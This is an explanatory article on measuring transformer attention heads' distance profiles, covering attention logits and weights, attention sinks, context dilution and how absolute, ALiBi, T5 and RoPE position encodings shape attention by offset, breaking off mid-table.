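# Measuring how attention head contributions vary with token distance in transformers

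## What does it mean for an attention head to depend on token distance?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and they differ greatly in how far back they reach. Some read almost entirely from the token just before the current one, while others read from relevant words hundreds or thousands of tokens back. A distance profile is a curve showing some measure of a head's contribution at each distance between two tokens. Such curves come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

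"Depends on distance" can mean that a head's attention, averaged over a lot of text, is higher at some distances than at others. It can also mean, more strictly, that moving the same two words further apart would by itself change how strongly one attends to the other. A head can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that matched nouns to adjectives purely by meaning would still attend mostly to nearby tokens.

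### How a head reads from other tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Transformer language models predict each next token from the tokens before it. The model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each position, the residual stream starts as a representation of the token there, and by the later layers it also contains information that attention heads have brought in from elsewhere in the text.

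Each layer contains several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A head takes the residual stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Loosely, the query encodes what position $i$ is looking for, the key encodes what a position has to offer as a match, and the value is what the position passes on to any token that attends to it. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$:

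$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This number is the attention logit. The divisor contains $d_k$, the number of coordinates in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues included it because the dot product of two random vectors with independent, unit-variance coordinates has variance $d_k$. Without it, heads with more coordinates per query and key would have larger logits.

Two more steps turn logits into attention. The causal mask sets the logit to minus infinity wherever the key comes after the query, which stops the model from reading ahead to the words it has to predict. The softmax then converts the remaining logits of each query into positive shares that sum to 1:

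$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The share $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

Papers use "attention score" for both the number before the softmax and the number after it. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) uses it for the first, while *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the second. Calling the first a "logit" and the second a "weight" avoids confusion, which matters because their curves can look quite different when plotted against token distance.

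### Where a head looks and what it copies

Written in one line, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that this expression contains two separate mechanisms. The query and key matrices, which they group as the query-key circuit, determine the weights $A_{ij}$ and therefore which tokens the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, the core of the output-value circuit, determines what the head copies from those tokens. Researchers can record all the attention weights in one run of a model and hold them fixed in a second, which makes the output-value side a linear operation they can study by itself.

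The separation produces a characteristic error. If a head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because it copies the same information from "keep" whichever later token attends to it.

Distance enters mostly on the query-key side. In the formulas above, only the mask refers to token position, so a model's designers have to supply position in some other way. With learned absolute positions, the model learns a vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the initial vector of the token there. ALiBi, the method of Press and colleagues, subtracts from each logit a penalty proportional to distance, at a rate that the designers fix for each head before training. Google's T5 model adds to each logit a learned bias that depends only on distance, with longer distances sharing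 values. RoPE (rotary position embedding), which Cheng and colleagues describe as the default in many large language models, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that the logit depends on the distance between the two tokens.

Press and colleagues note that ALiBi, T5 biases and RoPE all add no position information to the value vectors. In a model with one of these schemes, distance directly affects the attention weight a head gives a token, but not the token's value vector. But learned absolute position vectors are added to the residual stream, so the value vectors can include position information too.

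### Offset, and three things to plot against it

The offset, written Δ, is the query's position minus the key's position. Offset 0 is the query token itself and offset 1 is the previous token; the causal mask rules out negative offsets. A distance profile plots the attention logit, the attention weight, or the head's effect on the model's output against the offset, and these three measures can give different profiles.

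The logit depends directly on only one query and one key, while the weight also depends on the logits of the query's other keys. If a query has three keys with logits of 0, 1 and 3, the softmax gives them weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Adding a fourth key with a logit of 4 lowers the third key's weight to 0.26, although its logit is still 3. A dip in a weight profile may therefore reflect only higher logits at other offsets. However, adding 5 to every logit of a query leaves its weights unchanged, so a logit means little except in comparison with the other logits of the same query.

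A head's effect on the output also depends on the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to some default token when nothing in the text matches the pattern they respond to, and that the value vector there tends to be small, so the head adds little to the output despite the large attention weight. To correct for this, they plotted each weight multiplied by the norm of the value vector.

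However, the length of a head's contribution does not show its direction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found heads that attend to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59, and push the model towards it. In these heads, attention weight correlated with the strength of the push (above 0.81 across 500 samples). But they also found heads that attend to names in the same way and push the model away from them, so the two groups could look alike on a plot of attention weights.

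### From an attention matrix to a profile

The following table gives invented attention weights for one head on a six-token text. Each row is a query and each column is a key. Each row sums to 1, and the causal mask sets the weights above the diagonal to zero.

| Query | The (1) | cat (2) | sat (3) | on (4) | the (5) | mat (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
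| cat (2) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat (3) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on (4) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| the (5) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| mat (6) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

All pairs with the same offset lie on one diagonal. The main diagonal holds offset 0, the line just below it holds offset 1, and the bottom left corner holds the only pair at offset 5. In a text of $N$ tokens there are $N - \Delta$ pairs at offset Δ, and their average is

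$$\bar{A}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{N-\Delta} \sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

| Offset | Weights on the diagonal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is the distance profile. It has a clear peak at offset 1, and researchers classify heads using a number similar to the value at that peak. For example, *Through the Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper that sorted 192 heads using 50 short story passages, measured the fraction of attention that each head puts on the previous token.

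Other features of the curve need more careful interpretation. The value at offset 0 is high mostly because of the first row, where "The" can attend only to itself; without that row, it falls from 0.27 to 0.12. The slight rise after offset 3 comes from the first column. Many heads put spare attention on the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink, and the first token makes up a larger share of the average as the offset grows. The averages add up to 1.34 rather than 1 because each offset is averaged over a different set of queries.

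### Three types of head

Like the head in the table, previous-token heads put most of their attention on offset 1. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes their pattern in a heat map of the attention matrix as a steady line immediately below the main diagonal. These heads copy information about each token into the next position, where heads in later layers can use it.

Induction heads attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head must both attend to that token and make the model more likely to predict it.

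Retrieval heads attend to relevant content across long distances, often to copy it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) detects them by hiding a sentence in a long text, asking the model about it, and measuring how much of the sentence each head copies. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token as the model writes it.

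A previous-token head attends at offset 1 in any text. An induction head's offset depends on the text: if the current word last appeared 10 tokens ago, the head attends at offset 9, and if it last appeared 200 tokens ago, at offset 199. A retrieval head's offset also depends on the text, because the head attends to the hidden sentence wherever it appears.

A head is also not always the natural unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces called subcomponents and found that some computations in the attention layers span several heads. It can therefore make sense to draw a profile for part of a head as well as for the whole head.

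### Peaked, monotone and flat profiles

A peaked profile has a distinct maximum at one offset or in a narrow band of offsets, which can be short or long. Cheng and colleagues averaged the attention weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, over long prompts. They found some heads that concentrate on offsets 0, 1 and 2, and others that concentrate on offsets above 500. A peak could occur because the position encoding fixes the offset or because relevant tokens repeatedly appear there in the text.

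A monotone profile only falls or only rises as the offset grows. To interpret one, we have to determine whether the head responds to distance itself or to words that tend to be near (or far).

A flat profile hardly changes with the offset. It can come from a head that does not depend on distance, or from one that concentrates sharply on a different distance each time, because averaging smooths out the peaks.

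The shape of the profile can also depend on which quantity is plotted. A head that gives every available token the same logit has a flat logit profile, but its average attention weight falls with distance even though it has no preference for any distance. This happens because the second token in a text splits its attention between two tokens, while the sixth splits it among six. Early queries therefore give more weight to each token, and they are included in the averages for short offsets but not for long ones. In a six-token text, the average weight falls from 0.41 at offset 0 to 0.17 at offset 5.

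## How is a distance profile read from attention patterns?

The six-token table gave a profile by hand, but one short text is not enough to describe a head in a trained model. Researchers average over hundreds or thousands of texts instead, usually in five steps:

1. Choose a set of texts and cut them to the same length. Cheng and colleagues took 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long-context tasks, and cut each to 6,000 tokens.
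2. Run the model on every text and save the head's matrix of attention weights.
3. Remove tokens that attract attention whatever they contain. Cheng and colleagues left out all entries involving positions 1 to 4.
4. Average the remaining weights along each diagonal, then average the results across texts.
5. Report how much the weights vary around each average, as well as the average itself.

If $D$ is the set of texts and $\bar{A}_x(\Delta)$ is the diagonal average for text $x$, calculated as in the six-token example, the profile is

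$$\bar{A}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \bar{A}_x(\Delta)$$

Cheng and colleagues call a head "slash-dominant" at an offset if this average is at least 0.1. All three models they studied have such heads at offsets below 5. At offsets above 1,000, the peak averages are only around 0.001. That is still higher than the average of about 0.0004 that a head would have at offset 1,000 if it spread its attention evenly over each text.

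### Histograms and mean distance

Another option is to add up the weights on each diagonal without dividing by the number of queries. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, do this to find heads that can manage with only the most recent 1,024 tokens. They divide each total by the sum of all the totals, which gives a histogram of attention mass:

$$M(\Delta) = \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}(x), \qquad p(\Delta) = \frac{M(\Delta)}{\sum_{u \ge 0} M(u)}$$

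For the six-token example, the two methods give the following results.

| Offset | Total weight | Diagonal average | Share of attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.27 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.017 |

The diagonal average is the average attention given to the token at a particular offset, counting only queries that have a token there. The histogram is the share of the head's total attention that goes to each offset. These shares add up to 1, but they fall at large offsets partly because few queries have a token that far back.

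The mean attention distance reduces the histogram to one number:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)} = \sum_{\Delta} \Delta\, p(\Delta)$$

The head in the example has a mean distance of 1.05 tokens. Whether a value is high depends on the length of the text. With a causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly over $N$ tokens has a mean distance of $(N-1)/4$, which is about 7 tokens for a 28-token sentence and 256 for a 1,024-token window. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) therefore divides the mean distance by the sequence length. The paper gives one third as the result for even attention, which is correct when tokens can attend in both directions, but a causal mask lowers it to one quarter.

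### Attention distance in GPT-2 small

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured mean attention distance for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They used 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not part of the model's training data. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads over 97% did. Vig and Belinkov considered this attention uninformative and excluded it.

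Attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it did not rise steadily with depth. Layers 2 to 4 had the shortest distances, while layers 0 and 1 had longer ones, possibly because many of their heads spread attention widely. Heads within a single layer also differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens, so a layer's average is a poor guide to any particular head.

To find out whether long distances came from diffuse attention, they also computed the entropy of each query's weights, $-\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$. Entropy is zero when one token receives all the attention and grows as the weights become more even. Distance and entropy were moderately correlated across heads ($r = 0.61$). But head 1 in layer 5, which had the longest mean distance (14.2 tokens), had an entropy of just 0.41, lower than an even split between two tokens would give. This head attends to individual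 words in repeated phrases, and the repetitions are often far apart.

Vig and Belinkov also compared attention with dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, such as a verb and its subject. The probability that two tokens are linked was 0.42 for adjacent tokens, 0.07 at a distance of 5 and 0.02 at a distance of 10. Head 11 in layer 4 had the largest share of attention on grammatically linked tokens of any head (0.42), but this result is misleading because the head simply attends to the previous token, which is linked to the current one 42% of the time.

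These measurements cover single sentences averaging 27.7 tokens, so "long distance" here means about 14 tokens. The general pattern still appears in descriptions of much larger models. For example, *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes ordinary transformers as attending locally in lower layers and further back in higher ones, although it cites Vig and Belinkov as part of its evidence.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Prism Transformer*, used the same measure to compare two model designs, one with the same number of heads in every layer and one with fewer but wider heads in the early layers. At all three sizes tested, from 124 million to 757 million parameters, the second design had shorter attention distances in the early layers and longer ones in the middle layers. The two designs were alike in the final layers. Aggarwal trained each design three times, so the reported spread measures variation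 between training runs, not between heads or texts.

### Few queries have large offsets

A spike at the far end of a distance profile can come from a single word in one text, because few queries have a token that far back. In a 1,024-token text, 1,023 queries have a token at offset 1, but only 24 have one at offset 1,000. Suppose one query puts a weight of 0.9 on a repeated name and no other query attends at that offset. If the name is at offset 1, the weight adds less than 0.001 to the diagonal average. If it is at offset 1,000, it adds almost 0.04.

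The few pairs at large offsets all have queries from the end of the text and keys from the beginning, so anything peculiar to openings, such as titles, mainly affects this part of the curve.

One remedy is to use only late queries. Aggarwal averages over the second half of each 1,024-token window, where every query has at least 512 tokens before it, so the averages at all offsets up to 512 use the same queries. This also corrects the false decline for heads with no preference, so a head that gives every token the same logit has a flat weight profile up to offset 512.

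Another remedy is to group offsets into bins. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) studies the information that heads collect from different distances. It divides offsets 1 to 1,856 into 29 bins of 64 tokens and collects 24,000 samples per head in each bin. Equal sample sizes make the far bins as reliable as the near ones. But bins this wide would hide the difference between a previous-token head and a head that attends 50 tokens back, so they suit long distances better than short ones.

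### Attention sinks inflate long distances

Suppose every query in a 1,000-token text puts half its attention on the first token and the other half on the previous token. The head gets no useful information from beyond offset 1, yet its mean attention distance is about 250 tokens. Its diagonal averages are also misleading, because they appear to rise with distance. Only one query has the first token at any given offset, so that token adds $0.5/(1000-\Delta)$ to the average, which is 0.0006 at offset 100, 0.005 at offset 900 and 0.05 at offset 990.

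This problem affects most heads. According to the 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, the first token frequently receives the largest attention weight in 98% of heads in widely used language models.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention over all layers and heads at distances from 5 to 100 tokens in Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, attention fell by 76% between distances 5 and 20 and by 92% between 5 and 80. At 100 tokens it rose sharply again, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B it reached 3.7 and 2.6 times its level at distance 5. This happened because the sampling scheme sometimes landed on the first token at that distance, so Dangal and Shakya dropped the point from their analysis. An error confined to one distance is easy to spot, but a sink that slightly affects many distances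 would look like a real feature of the curve.

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token, or the first few, and report the attention they receive as a separate number. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this number the sink mass. The paper excludes the first query from the calculation because that query can only attend to itself, which would inflate the sink mass.

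After excluding attention to the first token, some researchers rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) does. This discards little, since attention to the first token barely affects the head's output, but it can make an inactive head look active. If a query gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to offset 1 and 0.04 to offset 2, the rescaled weights are 0.6 and 0.4. When Vig and Belinkov rescaled weights to compute entropy, they skipped any query that put more than 90% of its attention on the first token.

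Aggarwal's formula includes the first token. For a query at position 1,000, moving 1% of its attention from the previous token to the first token raises the mean distance by about 10 tokens, so part of the difference between the two designs may reflect stronger or weaker attention sinks.

Excluding the first token may not remove all sink-like attention from a distance profile. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that in Mistral-7B, after its sinks were excluded, commas, articles, newlines and similar tokens at least 65 tokens back still received about a sixth of the remaining attention. The paper argues that this attention also works like a sink, because the tokens carry no information relevant to the query. It is spread over many positions, so no simple cut-off removes it.

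### Weights shrink as the context grows

The softmax divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens a query can attend to, so a token's weight can fall as the context grows even if its logit stays the same. If a head gives one token a logit of 5 and every other token a logit of 0, that token receives a weight of 0.60 when the query can attend to 100 tokens, 0.13 when it can attend to 1,000 and 0.015 when it can attend to 10,000.

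This happens to any head whose logits all stay between $-B$ and $B$ for some fixed $B$. Every weight in a context of $t$ tokens then lies between $e^{-2B}/t$ and $e^{2B}/t$, as *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) notes, so no token can keep a constant share of the attention as the context grows without limit.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, measured the effect in a one-layer, one-head model with RoPE. They trained it to copy the token at a fixed offset $K$ in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. The weight on the correct token in a sequence of length $L$ is

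$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar{r}_L}$$

where $\bar{r}_L$ is the average, over the other tokens, of $e$ raised to the power of that token's logit minus the correct token's logit. This average hardly changes with length, so the weight falls in a predictable way. For $K = 3$, the fitted curve goes from 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.69 at 48. The peak stayed at the right offset at every length and in every training run. In other words, the height of the peak depended on the length of the text, but its location did not.

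Larger models appear to show a similar effect. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) averaged attention over heads and layers and found that the total weight within a local window of five tokens decreases later in the text, a decline it calls "locality decay". Dilution would produce this even if the heads' logits kept the same shape throughout, but the measurement cannot rule out other causes.

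Profiles are comparable only if the queries can attend to similar numbers of tokens, which is a good reason to cut all texts to one length. An even share of attention also depends on how many tokens the query can attend to, not on its distance from the key. Dangal and Shakya compare the attention at distance 80 (0.0011 to 0.0021) with an even share of 1/80, or 0.0125, but for a query at position 300, an even share would be 1/300, or 0.0033.

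### Averages can hide several behaviors

If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on offset 1 in half of all texts and on offset 50 in the other half, its profile averaged over texts has two peaks of 0.45. A head that puts 0.45 on each of these offsets in every text has the same profile. The mean distance is even less helpful. If the remaining 0.1 stays at offset 0, the mean is about 23 tokens for both heads, although neither ever attends at that distance.

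The standard deviation distinguishes the two heads, since at offset 1 it is 0.45 for the first and zero for the second. The standard error is not a substitute, because it measures uncertainty about the average. With 1,000 independent texts, the first head's standard error would be only 0.014, even though its weight is never close to the average of 0.45 in any text. Dangal and Shakya report extremely small p-values for the decline in their curves. These show that the overall average falls, but individual heads may not follow the same curve.

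Vig and Belinkov used a measure of variability that works across a whole head:

$$V = \frac{\sum_{x,i,j} \left| A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{ij} \right|}{2 \sum_{x,i,j} A_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average weight between positions $i$ and $j$ over all texts. A head with the same pattern in every text scores 0, and higher scores mean the pattern changes with the words. The switching head above scores 0.45 and the splitting head scores 0. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head in layer 4 scored 0.004.

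One can also remove the profile and examine the attention that remains. For models trained on text from artificial grammars, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) subtracted from each attention weight the head's average at the same offset. The remaining attention was strongly concentrated on tokens at the ends of grammatical units, a pattern the profile alone did not show. More recently, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* divided by the average instead. In Mistral-7B, tokens that came after a repeated stretch of text received between 1.7 and 4.6 times the average attention for their distance, depending on the length of the match.

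### Random tokens and natural text give different curves

A head that ignores position can still favor nearby tokens in natural text, as in the earlier example of nouns and adjectives. If its attention followed the dependency probabilities that Vig and Belinkov measured, its profile on Wikipedia text would fall by a factor of about 20 between offsets 1 and 10. The decline would disappear on random tokens, which have no grammar.

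However, random sequences can also create patterns in a distance profile. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores heads on blocks of 100 random tokens, with each block repeated once. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. That token is always at offset 99, so the head's profile would have a sharp peak there. The peak's location depends on the block length and would move to offset 49 with blocks of 50 tokens. Without the repetition, the head would rarely have an earlier occurrence to match, because with 20,000 possible tokens, the chance that a given token appeared among the previous 100 is about 0.5%.

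Measuring natural text and random tokens, and reporting their curves separately, is a first control for separating position from content. Cheng and colleagues repeated their measurements on 500 sequences of 6,000 random tokens. Most of the heads they had identified at offsets 0 to 4 kept more than half of their average weight, and the averages were generally similar to or higher than those on natural text, so these peaks did not depend on meaningful text.

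### Why logit and weight profiles have different shapes

Even with clean data, a head's logits and weights can produce different curves, partly because the softmax exaggerates differences. For example, if a query's logits at offsets 1 to 4 are 6, 4, 2 and 0, they fall in a straight line, but the weights are 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, which looks like a peak at offset 1.

The softmax can also hide a pattern. Suppose that nearby tokens have logits around 10, while the logits of distant tokens rise and fall between 0 and 3. The wave is obvious in a plot of logits, but a plot of weights looks flat at those distances because each distant token receives less than a thousandth of the weight of a nearby one. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found this in practice. The part of the logit that came from the positions of both tokens had a wavy shape, but after the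 softmax the attention was concentrated on nearby tokens and the wave had almost vanished.

A subtler reason is that averaging and the softmax do not commute. Take a query with 101 keys, 100 of which always have a logit of 0. The logit of the last key, at offset 20, is 4 in half of the texts and $-4$ in the other half. The average logit is 0 at every offset, so the logit profile is flat. But the key at offset 20 gets a weight of 0.35 when its logit is 4 and almost 0 when it is $-4$, for an average of 0.18. The other keys average 0.008, so the weight profile has a tall peak at offset 20.

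Logits are the better choice for studying how position affects a match, and weights for studying what the head ends up reading. Researchers who have saved only the weights can still recover differences between logits, since for any two keys of the same query

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

The softmax denominator cancels, so sinks and context length do not affect this difference. It has to be computed for each query before averaging, because averaging the weights first and then taking the logarithm gives a different result.

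## How does a model's position encoding turn distance into a score?

The position encoding determines which shapes a head's logit profile can have. With ALiBi or T5 biases, a head adds the same bias to the logit of every pair of words at a given distance. With RoPE, distance changes how well a particular query matches a particular key, so two pairs of words can have different profiles in the same head. The positional kernel is the part of a head's logit that depends only on the offset. We can read it directly from the parameters in some models but have to estimate it in others.

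### Position vectors added to the tokens

In a model with absolute positions, such as GPT-2, the vector entering the first layer is a sum $x_i = c_i + p_i$ of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Write $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt{d_k}$. Leaving aside the normalization that GPT-2 applies first, the logit is $x_i^\top M x_j$, and multiplying out the sums gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = c_i^\top M c_j + c_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M c_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

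*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion to compare encodings. The term $c_i^\top M c_j$ compares the two words regardless of their positions. The two mixed terms let the score depend on one word's content and the other's position. Only $p_i^\top M p_j$ is purely positional.

Even this last term doesn't have to depend only on the offset. A head could score positions 10 and 9 differently from positions 500 and 499, although both pairs have offset 1. The original transformer used fixed position vectors made of sines and cosines, and the dot product of two such vectors is a sum of cosines of the offset. *CRoPE* (2026) describes how a head can use this to attend to nearby tokens, provided that the position vectors are much longer than the token vectors and the query and key matrices leave them unchanged. With other matrices, the term can stop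 depending only on the offset. For learned position vectors, averaging the last term along each diagonal gives an approximate kernel, which researchers have measured in GPT-2's first layer. In deeper layers, $x_i$ also contains the output of earlier heads, so how to split it into content and position is a matter of interpretation.

The difference between encoding position and encoding offset matters when texts are longer than those seen in training. Singh and colleagues trained their small copying model with absolute positions and with RoPE. Both versions copied the previous token perfectly on 12-token sequences. At 48 tokens, the RoPE version was still right 83% of the time, while the absolute version was right about 7% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. The absolute version's peak had also moved away from offset 1. Training had shaped $p_i^\top M p_j$ only for positions up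 to 16, so its values beyond that range did not have to follow the same rule.

### Biases added to the logit

ALiBi and T5 both add a term $b(\Delta)$ to the logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b(\Delta)$$

ALiBi's term is $b(\Delta) = -m\Delta$, with a positive slope $m$ for each head. T5 takes its term from a learned table with one entry per group (or "bucket") of neighboring offsets, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains. In both cases the positional kernel is exactly $b(\Delta)$, and we can plot it without running the model.

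ALiBi's penalty multiplies a token's share by $e^{-m\Delta}$ before the softmax rescales the shares. With a slope of 0.5, this factor is less than 0.01% for a token 20 positions back. With a slope of 0.005, it is 90% at 20 positions and 0.7% at 1,000. T5's table is less restrictive, since the learned values can fall, rise or peak. But all offsets in a bucket have the same value, so the bias cannot distinguish offset 700, for example, from others in its bucket.

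Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, prove that strengthening a bias of the ALiBi kind always shifts attention towards nearby tokens. They study recommender systems, but the argument applies to any softmax. Multiply the bias by a strength $\alpha$, and let $S$ be the total weight on a chosen set of nearby tokens. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{dS}{d\alpha} = S(1-S)\left(\bar{b}_{\text{near}} - \bar{b}_{\text{far}}\right)$$

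where $\bar{b}_{\text{near}}$ and $\bar{b}_{\text{far}}$ are the attention-weighted average biases of the nearby tokens and of all the others. If the bias is never lower for a nearby token than for a distant one, the right-hand side cannot be negative, whatever the words are. This does not mean that every ALiBi head has a falling profile. At a slope of 0.005, a token 1,000 positions back loses 5 from its logit, and a good enough match in content can make up for that.

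An additive bias, though, applies the same kernel to every pair of words, so a head cannot use it to favor commas at offset 1 and names at offset 10. Gu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training six-layer models to classify the distance between two "trigger" words in random sequences. The model with RoPE learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy, and the one with absolute positions came second. ALiBi did poorly, and T5's biases failed entirely. On a second task, counting trigger words regardless of position, ALiBi did worst because the model could not switch off its fixed penalty, while the T5 model learned to bring its biases close to zero. Both tasks are artificial, but they isolate the ability to combine a word's identity with its distance.

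### RoPE as a sum of waves

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates. We can picture each pair as an arrow in a plane, with a length and an angle. Let $q_f$ be the query's arrow in pair $f$, at angle $\alpha_f$, and let $k_f$ be the key's arrow, at angle $\beta_f$. RoPE turns both arrows by $\theta_f$ radians per position, so a query at position $i$ ends up at angle $\alpha_f + i\theta_f$ and a key at position $j$ at $\beta_f + j\theta_f$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

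$$|q_f|\,|k_f| \cos\big((i-j)\theta_f + \alpha_f - \beta_f\big)$$

Adding up the pairs gives the logit as a function of the offset:

$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_f A_f \cos(\theta_f \Delta + \phi_f), \qquad A_f = |q_f|\,|k_f|, \quad \phi_f = \alpha_f - \beta_f$$

Each pair contributes a wave with an amplitude $A_f$ and a phase $\phi_f$. The model's designers set the rotary frequencies $\theta_f$, usually as $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d_k}$ for $f = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, with a base $b$ of 10,000. The fastest pair then turns by 1 radian per token and repeats every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes tens of thousands of tokens to repeat. Some models use a larger base, such as 500,000 in Llama 3, which makes the slow pairs even slower.

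The amplitudes and phases come from the queries and keys before rotation, which are computed from the residual stream vectors at the two positions using the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If either arrow in a pair has length zero, that pair's frequency adds nothing to the score. If all phases are zero, every wave has a maximum at offset 0, so the score can be higher at another offset only if some phases are nonzero.

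The formula depends on position only through $i - j$, but its amplitudes and phases depend on the two tokens. RoPE therefore gives an exact distance curve for each pair of query and key contents, but not necessarily a single curve for the whole head.

### A worked example with three frequencies

Suppose a head has only three pairs, with frequencies 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and amplitudes of 1, and ignore the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. To put the maximum at offset 2, we choose phases that make all three cosines equal 1 there: $\phi = -2$, $-0.2$ and $-0.02$. The logit becomes

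$$s(\Delta) = \cos(\Delta-2) + \cos\big(0.1(\Delta-2)\big) + \cos\big(0.01(\Delta-2)\big)$$

| Offset | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.1 | Frequency 0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 2.54 |
| 4 | −0.416 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 2.78 |
| 65 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 2.79 |

One token away from the peak, the sum drops to 2.54, almost entirely because of the fastest wave. But six tokens away, at offset 8, it is back up to 2.78, because the fastest wave has nearly completed a full turn. The 0.1 wave keeps the sum at offset 8 below the peak at offset 2. That wave completes a full turn after about 63 tokens, so at offset 65 only the slowest wave keeps the sum below its peak. A sharp peak therefore needs a fast frequency to separate it from its neighbors and slower ones to lower the repeats.

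The gaps between these logits are small, and their effect on the attention weights depends on the logits' scale. Suppose the query can attend to offsets 0 to 10, and we multiply all its logits by 1, 10 or 30 before the softmax.

| Offset | Weight (×1) | Weight (×10) | Weight (×30) |
|---|---|---|---|
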